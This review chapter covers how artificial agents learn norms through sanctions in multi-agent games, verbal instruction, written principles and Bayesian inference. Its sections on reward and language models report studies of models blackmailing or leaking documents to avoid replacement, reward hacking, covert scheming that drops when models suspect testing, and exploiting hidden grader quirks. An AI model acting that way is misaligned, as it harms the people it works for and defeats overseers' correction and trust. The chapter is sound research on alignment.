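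An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see what it has been doing. Each agent can fire a beam at any other agent in range. A first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

The agents learn from the beam as follows.

1. Whenever one agent has another in range and is able to fire, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All 16 agents receive all the records, as if gossip travelled instantly.
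2. Each agent uses the records to train a *classifier*, a neural network that looks at a scene *c* and gives the probability Ψ(*c*) that an agent in that position would fire. Training reduces the error −*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)), where *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. If the classifier gave a probability of 0.9, for example, the error is about 0.1 when the agent fired and 2.3 when it held its fire.
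3. The agent gets a bonus of 0.2 points for firing when its own classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5, and loses 0.4 points for firing when the probability is lower. This gives it a motive to punish what the group punishes.
4. Meanwhile it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the berries it eats, the hits it takes and these bonuses. Its policy also receives the classifier's prediction as an input.

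Over 20 runs, the most common berry came to fill more than half of the patches on average. The group also earned more reward than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The number of punishments stayed about the same, so the agents must have been choosing their targets differently. Gains were similar in ten runs of a second game, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, but the number of punishments rose.

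The winning colour depended partly on luck. The classifiers amplified whatever pattern of punishment arose early on, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this with the arbitrariness of real norms. It also means that an agent can learn to predict accurately what its group punishes without learning whether the rule is good.

The design makes up for the shortage of praise by counting every withheld punishment as approval, which is possible because the program records each opportunity to punish. In a cafeteria, people who say nothing about a tray may approve, but they may also be shy or looking at their phones. Not every hit in the game expresses disapproval either, since agents also fire to keep a rival away from a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues think the classifiers may at first learn something as simple as firing at anyone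 who might compete for a berry in view. At that stage, the supposed norm would partly reflect competition for berries rather than disapproval.

To see how much depends on gossip, the researchers ran the cleaning game again, letting each classifier learn only from sanctions its own agent had observed. The groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with public records. In these and earlier runs, the researchers stopped training the classifier after a fixed period. When they let training continue in another set of runs, the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell.

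They could not establish why, but one of their suggestions is that the classifier gradually loses what it learned. When nobody commits a violation any more, the records contain no examples of anyone punishing it, so the classifier may stop recognizing it and the violation can return. This would be the same problem as in the orderly cafeteria. Freezing the classifier prevents this loss, but also stops it from learning from changes in what the group punishes.

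Besides its policy, each agent has a separate classifier that estimates what the group would punish, and an engineer could show the classifier a scene and read off its estimate. This partly answers Malle and colleagues' complaint that learning from sanctions yields only behaviour. But the classifier falls well short of a norm representation, because it responds to how a scene looks and cannot output the instruction it is supposed to capture. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn only norms that have a visible cue, which in these games is the agents' colours.

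### Practice on a silly rule

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to follow and enforce norms that are fixed in advance. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries worth four points each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only one point to that agent. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn from experience which kind is poisonous.

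The experiment has three conditions. The first has no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry is taboo, and eating it marks an agent with a colour change that the other agents can see but it cannot. In the third, a harmless berry is also taboo, and eating it leaves the same mark. The researchers call this second taboo a *silly rule*, an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Any agent can punish any other, and the target loses 35 points. The punisher loses 20 points if the target is unmarked but gains 15 if it is marked. Even punishing a marked agent therefore leaves the group 20 points worse off.

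Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn to avoid it under either set of taboos, and after the initial learning their groups earned more in total than groups without rules, even with losses from punishment included. Punishment taught the agents something they could not find out for themselves, because it came much sooner after eating the poison than the poison's own harm did.

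More surprisingly, the groups with the silly rule earned the most for part of the training. The researchers trained 15 populations under each set of taboos and compared their earnings in ten successive periods. The silly-rule groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though only the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents first stop punishing unmarked agents, then get better at catching marked ones, and only then learn to avoid the taboo berries, because they have little reason to avoid a berry while punishment is rare and clumsy. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever rule was broken, whereas each agent has to learn separately which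 berries to avoid. The extra practice with the harmless berry therefore made punishment of poison-eaters more reliable. Later in training, agents with two taboo berries around them ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

Comparisons between populations partly support this account. Populations whose agents punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with the single taboo (*r* = −0.79) but weaker with both taboos, where it could have been chance (*r* = −0.39, *p* = 0.15). To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed them alone in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more, and punished the marked agent more, than those trained without it.

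These results depend on conditions that a newcomer to a real community would not have. The program marks every offender without error and rewards each correct punishment, so the agents never have to work out the rule from ambiguous behaviour. The silly rule's advantage also appeared only in the middle of training. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement is a skill that takes practice. It is weaker evidence that this is part of the reason human societies have so many pointless rules, a claim Köster and colleagues make more cautiously.

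In the empty room, agents trained with both taboos avoided the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. They could not have learned from the sanctions that one rule protects them from poison and the other does nothing, because breaking either rule brings the same mark and the same punishment. If the group wanted to drop its pointless rules, these agents could not help it decide which ones to keep.

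### A norm or a price?

An agent in the berry world leaves the taboo berries alone because eating one risks a loss of 35 points for a gain of four. If a taboo berry were worth 100 points, an agent that compared the gain with the possible loss would eat it. Vinitsky and colleagues came close to testing this in their cleaning game, where an agent normally lost two points for firing when its classifier predicted that the group would not. In one set of runs, they cut the penalty to 0.9, slightly less than the one point an apple was worth, so an agent could profit from a disapproved shot that won it an apple. The group's total earnings fell slightly.

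Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that this is a general limit of training by reward, including the training that turns language models into assistants and agents. Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal for its employer and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. They say that this instruction, understood as a norm, covers every form of disclosure, including forwarding, quoting and paraphrasing, and so applies to cases nobody has thought of. It also excludes certain reasons. If the negotiation stalls and leaking a message would rescue it, that doesn't count in favour of leaking at all. The norm can still give way to another norm, for instance if a message contains a threat to somebody's safety.

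Baum and colleagues argue that reward cannot convey this. Training of this kind changes the agent only through the reward it assigns to behaviour. Because a reward is a number, it can express "do not disclose" only as a penalty for disclosing. An agent that chooses by weighing gains against penalties will therefore disclose whenever the gain is large enough, even if it is certain to be caught.

As evidence, Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who put sixteen language models into simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Models from every developer did so at least occasionally, and two models blackmailed in 96% of runs, even though models wrote in their reasoning that the act was wrong. Explicit instructions against the behaviour reduced it but did not end it. This fits the idea that the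 models treated breaking the norm as carrying a penalty, which the stakes outweighed. It would also fit models that had never learned the norm firmly. Baum and colleagues note that the experiment cannot show how often models behave this way, because its scenarios were built to leave only one way out.

Trainers can increase the penalty for any violation they see, but an agent at work may meet stakes that never came up in training. A more drastic remedy would rank the norm strictly above the task. Baum and colleagues accept that this would prevent any gain from outweighing the norm. They object that practical methods enforce the ranking only approximately, and that the ranking fixes in advance which consideration gives way in every situation. An agent that ranked confidentiality above everything else, for example, would keep quiet even about the threat.

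Malle and colleagues also use numbers to settle conflicts between norms, assigning each norm a degree of normative demand. But an agent could use these numbers to weigh one norm against another without ever weighing a profit against a norm.

When a norm should hold no matter what an agent would gain by breaking it, Baum and colleagues prefer to remove the option of breaking it. For example, every email to someone outside an approved list would go through a check that the agent cannot alter, and a person would decide on exceptions. They admit this works better for blocking access to a file than for catching a secret that the agent has paraphrased in an otherwise legitimate message.

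The argument is weakest where it assumes that a trained agent will treat a prohibition the way its reward does. A single number can express a prohibition only as a penalty, but the reward is a training tool, and a trained network need not contain a copy of it or use one to choose its actions. Suppose that in training each disclosure loses 10 points and the deals at stake are worth at most 8. An agent that never discloses and an agent that discloses only for deals worth more than 10 would behave identically and earn the same reward. Which of the two emerges therefore depends on other things, such as how the network tends to generalise. If the employer later uses the agent on a deal worth 50, only the second kind would disclose the information.

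Baum and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that something like a constraint might form inside a network, though nothing in the training would favour it and no behavioural test could reveal it. An earlier version, *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), presented the limit as one on what the trained system itself can hold. The later paper applies it only to what the training objective encodes. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the later paper's subtitle, that alignment training "cannot instill norms". It implies that reward alone does not guarantee that an agent will keep a norm when the stakes are higher than any it met in training.

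Developers also train models without reward, through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce examples of good conduct or documents that explain the norms. Baum and colleagues grant in a footnote that this method does not penalize violations, so their point about prices does not apply to it. They also report that the developer of one of the blackmailing models later trained its models on documents about their intended principles and on stories about ethical AI systems. These models reportedly never resorted to blackmail in the same test. But Baum and colleagues argue that such training, like training by reward, cannot check conduct that nobody records.

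Even so, the result suggests that texts can teach a model something that is at least harder for rewards to override. But later training by reward may undo what it learned. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026) on a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests. When a visible grader rewarded answering, the model answered such requests in 0.7% of cases before the researchers trained it on tasks whose scoring it could exploit. Afterwards it answered in 29%, even while writing in its reasoning that it should refuse.

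Human learning is perhaps the most serious challenge to the argument, because people learn many of their norms from praise and blame, yet not everyone follows those norms only to gain praise or avoid blame. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm for some further end, such as avoiding punishment, from those who find compliance rewarding in itself. It suggests measuring the difference by how much a person's compliance depends on outside rewards, and it predicts that most people will have mixed motives. So a person who learned a norm by being scolded can come to follow it even when breaking it would make them money.

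Baum and colleagues discuss people mainly in terms of trust. They say we rely on colleagues whose motives we cannot check because we can hold them to account afterwards, whereas a trained policy has no lasting interests that a sanction could affect. This may be a good reason to trust machines less, but it does not explain how people learn norms from sanctions. A more likely explanation is that people seldom sanction others without also explaining why. A father who scolds his son for reading his sister's diary will usually add that it is private, and the boy can ask whether postcards are private too.

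## What can be learned by being told?

If a father tells his son not to read other people's diaries, the son can ask whether the rule also covers postcards, and the father can answer before anyone reads one. If the father only frowns or demonstrates, the son has much less to ask about.

### How people state norms

It is hard to say how often adults do this. Malle and colleagues suspect that it is rare, and cite a study of two children's talk at home. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children’s Everyday Conversations*, searched transcripts from when the children were between two and a half and five years old for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean". They found 1,333 conversations about moral matters. This figure doesn't measure how often adults laid down rules, and the search would probably miss instructions such as "shoes off, please". The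 children mostly took an active part, asking for reasons, giving their own, and approving or disapproving of how other people behaved. The study is therefore weak evidence that instruction is rare. It suggests that a good deal of instruction takes place in conversation, though the sample was only two children, who differed considerably.

Speakers can also state a norm without using "should" or "must". A mother who tells her son "You don't put your elbows on the table" is stating a rule, even if his elbows are on the table as she speaks. Her "you" refers to people in general. *How "you" makes meaning* (Bownds, 2017) describes six experiments in which Orvell, Kross and Gelman found that people use this generic "you" to express norms. It suits norms because, according to *That's how "you" do it*, children think of norms as general and preferences as individual.

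Children also infer a norm when they hear the generic "you". Orvell, Elli and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the rules of the game*, described unfamiliar actions to 146 children aged four to nine, using either "I" or a generic pronoun ("you" or "we"). The children judged the actions described with "you" or "we" to be the correct ones, and picked the speaker who used those words as the one following the rules. The effect was clearest when they heard the generic version first, and it did not change significantly with age. Salvador, Orvell and colleagues (2022), in *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*, point out that Spanish has a formal and an informal "you" as well as separate markers for people in general. A machine that had learned to recognise norms from the English "you" would have to learn the Spanish markers separately.

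Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies of how finely words can distinguish the strength of demands. In the last study, Malle asked 190 English speakers to imagine that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they were joining. They rated how strongly the community wanted an action done, or wanted to deter people from doing it, if the teacher described it with a word such as "expected" or "barred", on a scale from 1 (a little bit) to 11 (extremely). Malle then kept the words that people distinguished most clearly.

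| Word for a prescribed action | Average rating | Word for a prohibited action | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

People agreed closely on the order of the words. In an earlier study of the series, they also distinguished between kinds of permission, with "permitted" leaning slightly towards encouragement and "tolerated" slightly towards discouragement. A newcomer can therefore learn from one well-chosen word how strongly an action is encouraged or discouraged, which they might otherwise have to estimate from many frowns. Malle leaves open whether the words keep their order for every kind of action, and whether they are evenly spaced. Participants also judged the words in isolation,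 whereas a polite host may say "we'd prefer it if you took your shoes off" and mean that it is required.

### When telling works better than showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in an online game for pairs of adults. The learner steered a figure among coloured shapes and had eight seconds to collect the good ones. Only the teacher could see which shapes earned a point and which lost one. After each of ten rounds, some teachers typed messages to the learner, while others replayed the round as the learner watched.

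In the easiest version, a single feature decided whether a shape was good or bad. All blue shapes might be good, for example, and all pink ones bad. In a harder version, the value depended on two features together, so the good shapes might be the filled pink ones and the hollow blue ones. A third version was harder still. At the end, the learner had to say which of the eight kinds of shape were good.

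Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who had received messages knew more of the rule, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who had only watched tended to infer a rule that was too simple. After seeing a teacher collect mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

Norms can have the same structure as the filled pink and hollow blue shapes. Suppose that in a cafeteria the staff clear their own trays on weekdays and guests clear theirs at weekends. A visitor who watched for a week would see both groups clear their trays on some days and leave them on others, and might well give up and conclude that people do as they like. Someone could prevent this mistake by telling the visitor the rule in one sentence.

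In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colour, shape and filling of the objects from half of the teachers, who knew only where the good ones were. These teachers' messages read like directions to particular objects, such as "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. In three-quarters of them the teacher collected as many points as possible, which takes no knowledge of what the learner can see but leaves the learner to find the rule. With the harder of the experiment's two rules, teachers rated demonstrating as easy but learners rated watching as hard. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had also found, earlier, that demonstration is more robust than explanation when the teacher and the learner perceive different things.

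So telling works well if both sides already share the concepts. "Guests leave their trays" does not help a robot that cannot tell a guest from an employee, though the robot could still copy the person in front of it. The game also left out much of how people teach norms. Nobody made demands, and the learners could not ask questions, while the two children in Cole Wright and Bartsch's study asked many. For some skills, such as dance or cooking, teachers rely heavily on demonstration even though they have plenty of words for what they do.

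### What an instruction leaves out

According to Malle and colleagues, instructions always leave both the context and the action partly unspecified. This matters because norms depend closely on context. When the researchers asked people which actions were prescribed in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A context includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role.

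Suppose a librarian tells a new shelving robot, "Be quiet in the library." The robot learns where the rule applies and roughly what to do. It still has to work out whether "quiet" means silent or just soft, whether the rule covers its squeaking wheel, and whether it holds in the entrance hall or during children's story hour. It also has to work out whether it may raise its voice to warn a reader wearing headphones who hasn't noticed the fire alarm.

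Almost anyone would want the robot to make as much noise as it takes, but it could reach that conclusion in two ways. It might add an exception to the rule, "unless the fire alarm is ringing". Or it might keep the rule as it was and let the stronger norm of warning people in danger override it. In the headphones case, both lead to the same behavior. During an announced test of the alarm, the exception would still allow the robot to shout because the bell is ringing, but the stronger norm would give it no reason to, since nobody is in danger.

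The librarian could have prevented some of this trouble by adding that people are trying to read. The robot could then work out that story hour is different and that the squeaking wheel is a problem. But reasons can also mislead. After the last reader has gone home, the reason no longer applies, yet the librarian may still not want the robot to play the radio. The robot would have to ask, or watch what the other staff do in the evening.

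Malle and colleagues count building norms into a robot as another form of instruction. A robot programmed with the rule "if C, then A" still has to recognise when C holds and choose a particular form of A.

### A system that learns norms from sentences

Malle and colleagues (2019) cited robots that had learned recipes from written texts and new actions from spoken commands. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a system that learns social norms from plain English sentences and stores them explicitly. It processes a sentence such as "Do not eat on the bus" in four steps.

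1. A parser works out the grammar of the sentence and links each word to concepts in a large knowledge base. Where a word is ambiguous, the parser keeps the alternatives. "Run", for example, could be what a person does in a park or what water does in a sink.
2. A set of hand-written rules checks whether the sentence introduces a norm. One group of rules looks for an evaluation, such as "you should" or "do not", and another looks for a frequency, such as "people often". In either case the rules then expect a human action and possibly a place, and this expectation eliminates the running water.
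3. The system fills in a *frame*, a record with a slot each for the behaviour, the context, the evaluation and the prevalence. Here the behaviour is eating, the context is a bus and the evaluation is "impermissible". The prevalence slot stays empty, because the speaker has not mentioned how often people eat on buses.
4. If the system already has a frame for eating on the bus, it adds the sentence to that frame as a further piece of evidence. Otherwise it stores the new frame.

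The separate slots keep what people ought to do apart from what they usually do. After reading "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", the system has one frame for stealing, with "impermissible" in one slot and "sometimes" in the other. Olson and Forbus contrast this with the definition from Malle and his co-authors, which links the two. They give the example of cheating, which many people do even though most condemn it. A frame needs only one slot filled, so the system can store what it has been told without inferring the rest.

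The separation depends on the form of the sentence, though, and speakers don't always use the form that matches their meaning. Olson and Forbus treat "People never eat on the bus" as a report that could be true or false. But a father may say it to tell his daughter not to eat the sandwich she is unwrapping. The system would record his remark as evidence of prevalence and learn nothing about the demand, whereas the children who heard "you" and "we" in Orvell and colleagues' experiment learned the norm.

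The evaluation slot is coarser than the prevalence slot, which can take five values, from "never" to "continuously". For evaluation, the system turns "should", "must", "ought to" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" into "obligatory". It turns "can" and "may" into "optional", on the assumption that a speaker who meant something stronger would have said so. The five grades of prohibition that Malle's participants distinguished would have to be recorded as a single value.

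Olson and Forbus also describe what happens when teachers disagree. A bus driver says that passengers may eat, two friends say not to, a stranger says that one should, and a sign reads "You can eat on the bus." The system gives each statement the same weight and combines them with a mathematical theory of evidence. It ends up with a belief of roughly 0.47 in each of "optional" and "impermissible". Most passengers would presumably trust the driver and the sign over two friends. Because the system records where each statement came from, a later version could weight them differently.

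The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences that stated norms or frequencies, some written by them and some simplified from etiquette books and web pages. They added 135 that did not, including near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library." The system recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the 135. After it had stored the norms, they asked it 94 questions, such as "How often is someone singing at a recital?", and it answered them all correctly.

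The perfect score shows that the system stored and retrieved norms accurately, but not that it could apply them to new cases. Each question concerned something the system had just read, in wording its rules could handle. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the rules cover only single actions and simple locations. The system could record that being quiet is obligatory in the library, but not that a fire alarm is an exception, because the slot for the location holds only a type of place. They also acknowledge that the system cannot judge whether a norm it has learned is a bad one.

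### Training language models on written principles

Language models can read far more varied sentences than these, including rules with exceptions and reasons. What a model learns from a written norm depends on how its developer uses the text. The developer can put the rule into the prompt, which the model reads before it starts a task. The developer can also have a judge, usually another model, use the rule to score the model's behaviour during training. Or the developer can train the model directly on the text, so that it learns to predict the words.

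A rule in the prompt is the closest counterpart of the librarian's instruction. The developer can change it at any time by editing a line, without changing the model's parameters. But models do not always follow such a rule, as Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment showed.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used written principles to train an assistant. A model first answered requests designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better, and the researchers based the reward for reinforcement learning on these choices. People who compared the results found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human feedback, although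 nobody had labelled its training answers for harmfulness. Neither stage required the assistant to learn the wording of the principles. It practised answers that agreed with them, much as a child might learn manners from parents who follow an etiquette book she never sees.

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI set out to teach the model the text as well. They first put the relevant safety policy into the prompt and had a model reason about it step by step before answering. A judge, also given the policy, selected the good examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the answers and the reasoning, which quoted the policy, so that the model had to recall the policy itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a judge that could again consult the policy. The improvement extended to requests in other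 languages and in encoded form, even when the training examples had all been in plain English.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used the method to train two OpenAI models on a short set of principles against acting covertly or deceiving people. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. The trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that somebody was probably testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

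Other experiments have trained models on documents directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) wrote texts describing 52 invented quirks of the systems that score a model's answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit all but a few of the quirks. The model also exploited the remaining ones, which it had only read about. So a model can act on something it knows only from a text, at least after practice with similar cases. However, the texts described what earns a high score, and the model may have treated this as a tip rather than a norm.

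Texts can also change behaviour without recommending anything. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that described an AI system as often gaming its tests. The documents gave no examples of how to do it, yet the models gamed tests more afterwards. Standard further training removed the most serious cases. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents earlier, while the models were first learning from text. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well cut the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and documents about systems behaving badly raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

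These documents mostly describe what AI systems do, so they are closer to evidence of what is common than of what is required. A model trained on them does not store the two separately, and a text that condemns cheating as widespread may teach it that systems like it cheat. Developers now also write texts that give reasons. Much of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 explains why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. In Baum and colleagues' example of models that stopped blackmailing, the training combined documents about principles with stories of good conduct, so the example cannot show which made the difference.

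A more revealing experiment would train one model on documents in which AI systems rarely cheat and nobody objects when they do, and another on documents in which they often cheat and everybody objects. If the second model cheated less than the first, it would have learned from what people demand and not just from what is common.

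## How can a learner infer a rule from scattered evidence?

Newcomers rarely hear a whole rule in one sentence. A visitor to a library might hear the librarian scold three readers, one for taking a call, one for playing a voice message and one for a loud ringtone. The library may ban phone noise or all noise. Both rules fit all three rebukes, so the visitor needs some other reason to prefer one.

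### Bayes' rule and the size of a rule

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the cafeteria visitor's updating, can provide that reason. In symbols, the probability of a rule *h* given the evidence *D* is

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*D* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

Here P(*h*) is the rule's starting probability, P(*D* | *h*) is how likely the evidence would be if the rule held, and the sum covers every rule the learner is considering. With only two rules, it is easier to use odds. The learner multiplies the earlier odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one rule than under the other.

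Suppose, for illustration, that the phone rule covers 4 kinds of act and the general noise rule covers 12, including those 4. Suppose also that, under each rule, every kind of act it covers is equally likely to be the next violation the visitor sees. The three violations then have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the phone rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the noise rule, which gives a likelihood ratio of 27 in favour of the phone rule. If the visitor initially thought the noise rule was three times as probable, the odds would shift from 3 to 1 against the phone rule to 9 to 1 in its favour.

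Among the rules that fit all the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support, and its advantage multiplies with each new example. Psychologists call this the *size principle*. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

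The library calculation works only if the rebukes are a fair sample of the violations. A visitor who spent the morning in a corridor where readers go to use their phones would hear phone users rebuked under either rule, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

### How far people extend a rule

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that the size principle, which researchers already used to explain how people learn words, also explains some of the moral distinctions people draw. One is the distinction between doing something and letting it happen. For example, most people who learn that they must not litter do not conclude that they must stop everyone else from littering.

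In the experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw sample violations in which somebody did something that caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to similar actions, but not to cases in which somebody failed to prevent the outcome. They learned that the rule covered such failures too only when the examples included some. The size principle predicts this, because a rule against causing the outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it. If the wider rule held, it would be a strange coincidence for every example to be an action.

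People's starting odds also depend on the rules they already know. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* reports a study in which some participants first saw laws that people could break by accident, while others saw laws that covered only what people did on purpose. The first group was more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too. A newcomer from a community with many strict rules would presumably start with different odds from a newcomer who grew up with lenient rules.

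In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested a more precise prediction of the size principle, about *whom* a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island of about a hundred Hibbles and Glerks, the invented peoples from Roberts, Gelman and Ho's experiments. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each with the message "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

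The researchers varied the size of the group that the four violators came from. If a rule for that group alone would cover a fraction β of the island, a learner who starts at even odds and sees *n* violations should give odds of βⁿ to 1 that the rule covers everybody. For four violators from a group that makes up 20% of the island, the odds are 1 to 625. The table compares the model's predictions with how often people applied the rule to the other group. The researchers tested the children, who were between five and eight years old, in only two of the conditions.

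| Size of the violators' group | Unbiased model | 480 adults | 120 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction. Children aged seven and eight limited the rule to the violators' group more often when that group was small (33% of usable trials) than when it was large (18%). Younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions. In a fourth condition for adults, where a single group made up the whole island, 70% extended the rule to an outsider.

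Partington and colleagues conclude that people learn the scope of rules roughly as a Bayesian would, but start with a bias towards rules that cover everyone. This bias can't account for the whole gap, because whatever odds a learner starts with, a group four times as large should multiply the odds of a rule for everybody by 4 for each example, or by 256 for four examples. The adults' odds rose by a factor of about 2.4. If the percentages reflect how strongly people believed in each rule, they gave four examples less weight than the formula gives one. Perhaps they did not regard four islanders picked out in one video as independent pieces of evidence. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the size principle's prediction than for its formula.

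*Learning social rules* raises a different objection. Staying close to the examples makes sense for an arbitrary rule, but people can ask what a rule is for, and a rule that fits its examples perfectly may serve its purpose badly. The library visitor might reason that readers come for quiet, and that a shouted conversation would disturb them as much as a ringtone. If this made the general noise rule a hundred times as probable as the phone rule before any rebukes, it would still be nearly four times as probable after three rebukes about phones. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner who expected rules to cover only actions would need examples of these failures before treating them as wrongs.

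### Prohibitions that nobody breaks

In all these cases somebody identified a violation. If everyone obeys and nobody comments, the learner's only evidence is that nobody performs the action. If ten people follow a path around a lawn and none of them cuts across the grass, whether this suggests a prohibition depends on how many would have liked to cut across.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of walkers take the shortcut when they are free to, and that a prohibition stops 95% of those. Without a prohibition, the probability that none of the ten crosses is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. With one, each walker crosses with probability 0.015, so the probability that none does is 0.985¹⁰, or about 0.86. Seeing nobody cross is therefore about 30 times as likely with a prohibition as without one. If the shortcut led somewhere dull and only 2% would take it when free to, the probabilities would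 be about 0.82 without a prohibition and 0.99 with one, and the ratio would fall to about 1.2. The observer would then have to watch nearly 180 people keep off the grass, rather than ten, to reach a ratio of 30.

So a learner can't infer a prohibition without some idea of what people want. An observer who wrongly believed that 30% of people wanted to cross the dull lawn would become confident of a prohibition after seeing ten people stay off it, even though they were only indifferent. In the first case, a single person who does cross divides the odds of a prohibition by 20, which nearly cancels the evidence from the ten who did not.

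*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* surveys earlier methods, including several that let machines find prohibitions when nobody enforces them. A program can look for rare actions, steps missing from a familiar sequence, or plans that take a detour to avoid something. The lawn example suggests that rarity is the weakest of these signs. A detour is stronger evidence because it shows that someone had a reason to go that way but took extra trouble to avoid the direct route. According to the survey, Cranefield and co-authors introduced Bayesian hypothesis testing to this field, in which a program compares candidate norms by how well they explain what it has observed. The algorithm by Savarimuthu and colleagues had instead relied on sanctions to identify prohibitions.

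Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want, in the form of rewards, from how they behave. A learner that uses it and sees ten people walk around a lawn could conclude that people dislike walking on grass, even if they avoid it because they think it is forbidden. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, note that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A later version of the method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, has a principled way to choose one of these functions, but the choice does not tell the learner which reason people have for avoiding the grass.

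*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, in its basic form, takes the reward as known and searches for constraints that would explain why people pass up options with higher rewards. In the lawn calculation, the 30% would already be filled in, so the engineer must get it from somewhere else, for example by watching the same people cross other lawns where nobody objects. Even then, a constraint could reflect a fence or a fear of snakes as easily as a norm.

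### A learner that assumes everyone shares the rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that make such inferences about dozens of rules at once. A Markov game is a mathematical model in which several agents repeatedly choose actions that together change the state of the world, and each agent collects its own rewards. Their *norm-augmented Markov game* adds norms, each a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied or 1 if it has broken the norm. Every agent assumes that all the others almost always comply with one shared set of norms and otherwise pursue their own rewards. It doesn't know which norms are in the set, so it keeps a probability for each. Violating a norm reduces the agent's reward, and the expected loss grows with the probability it assigns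 to the norm.

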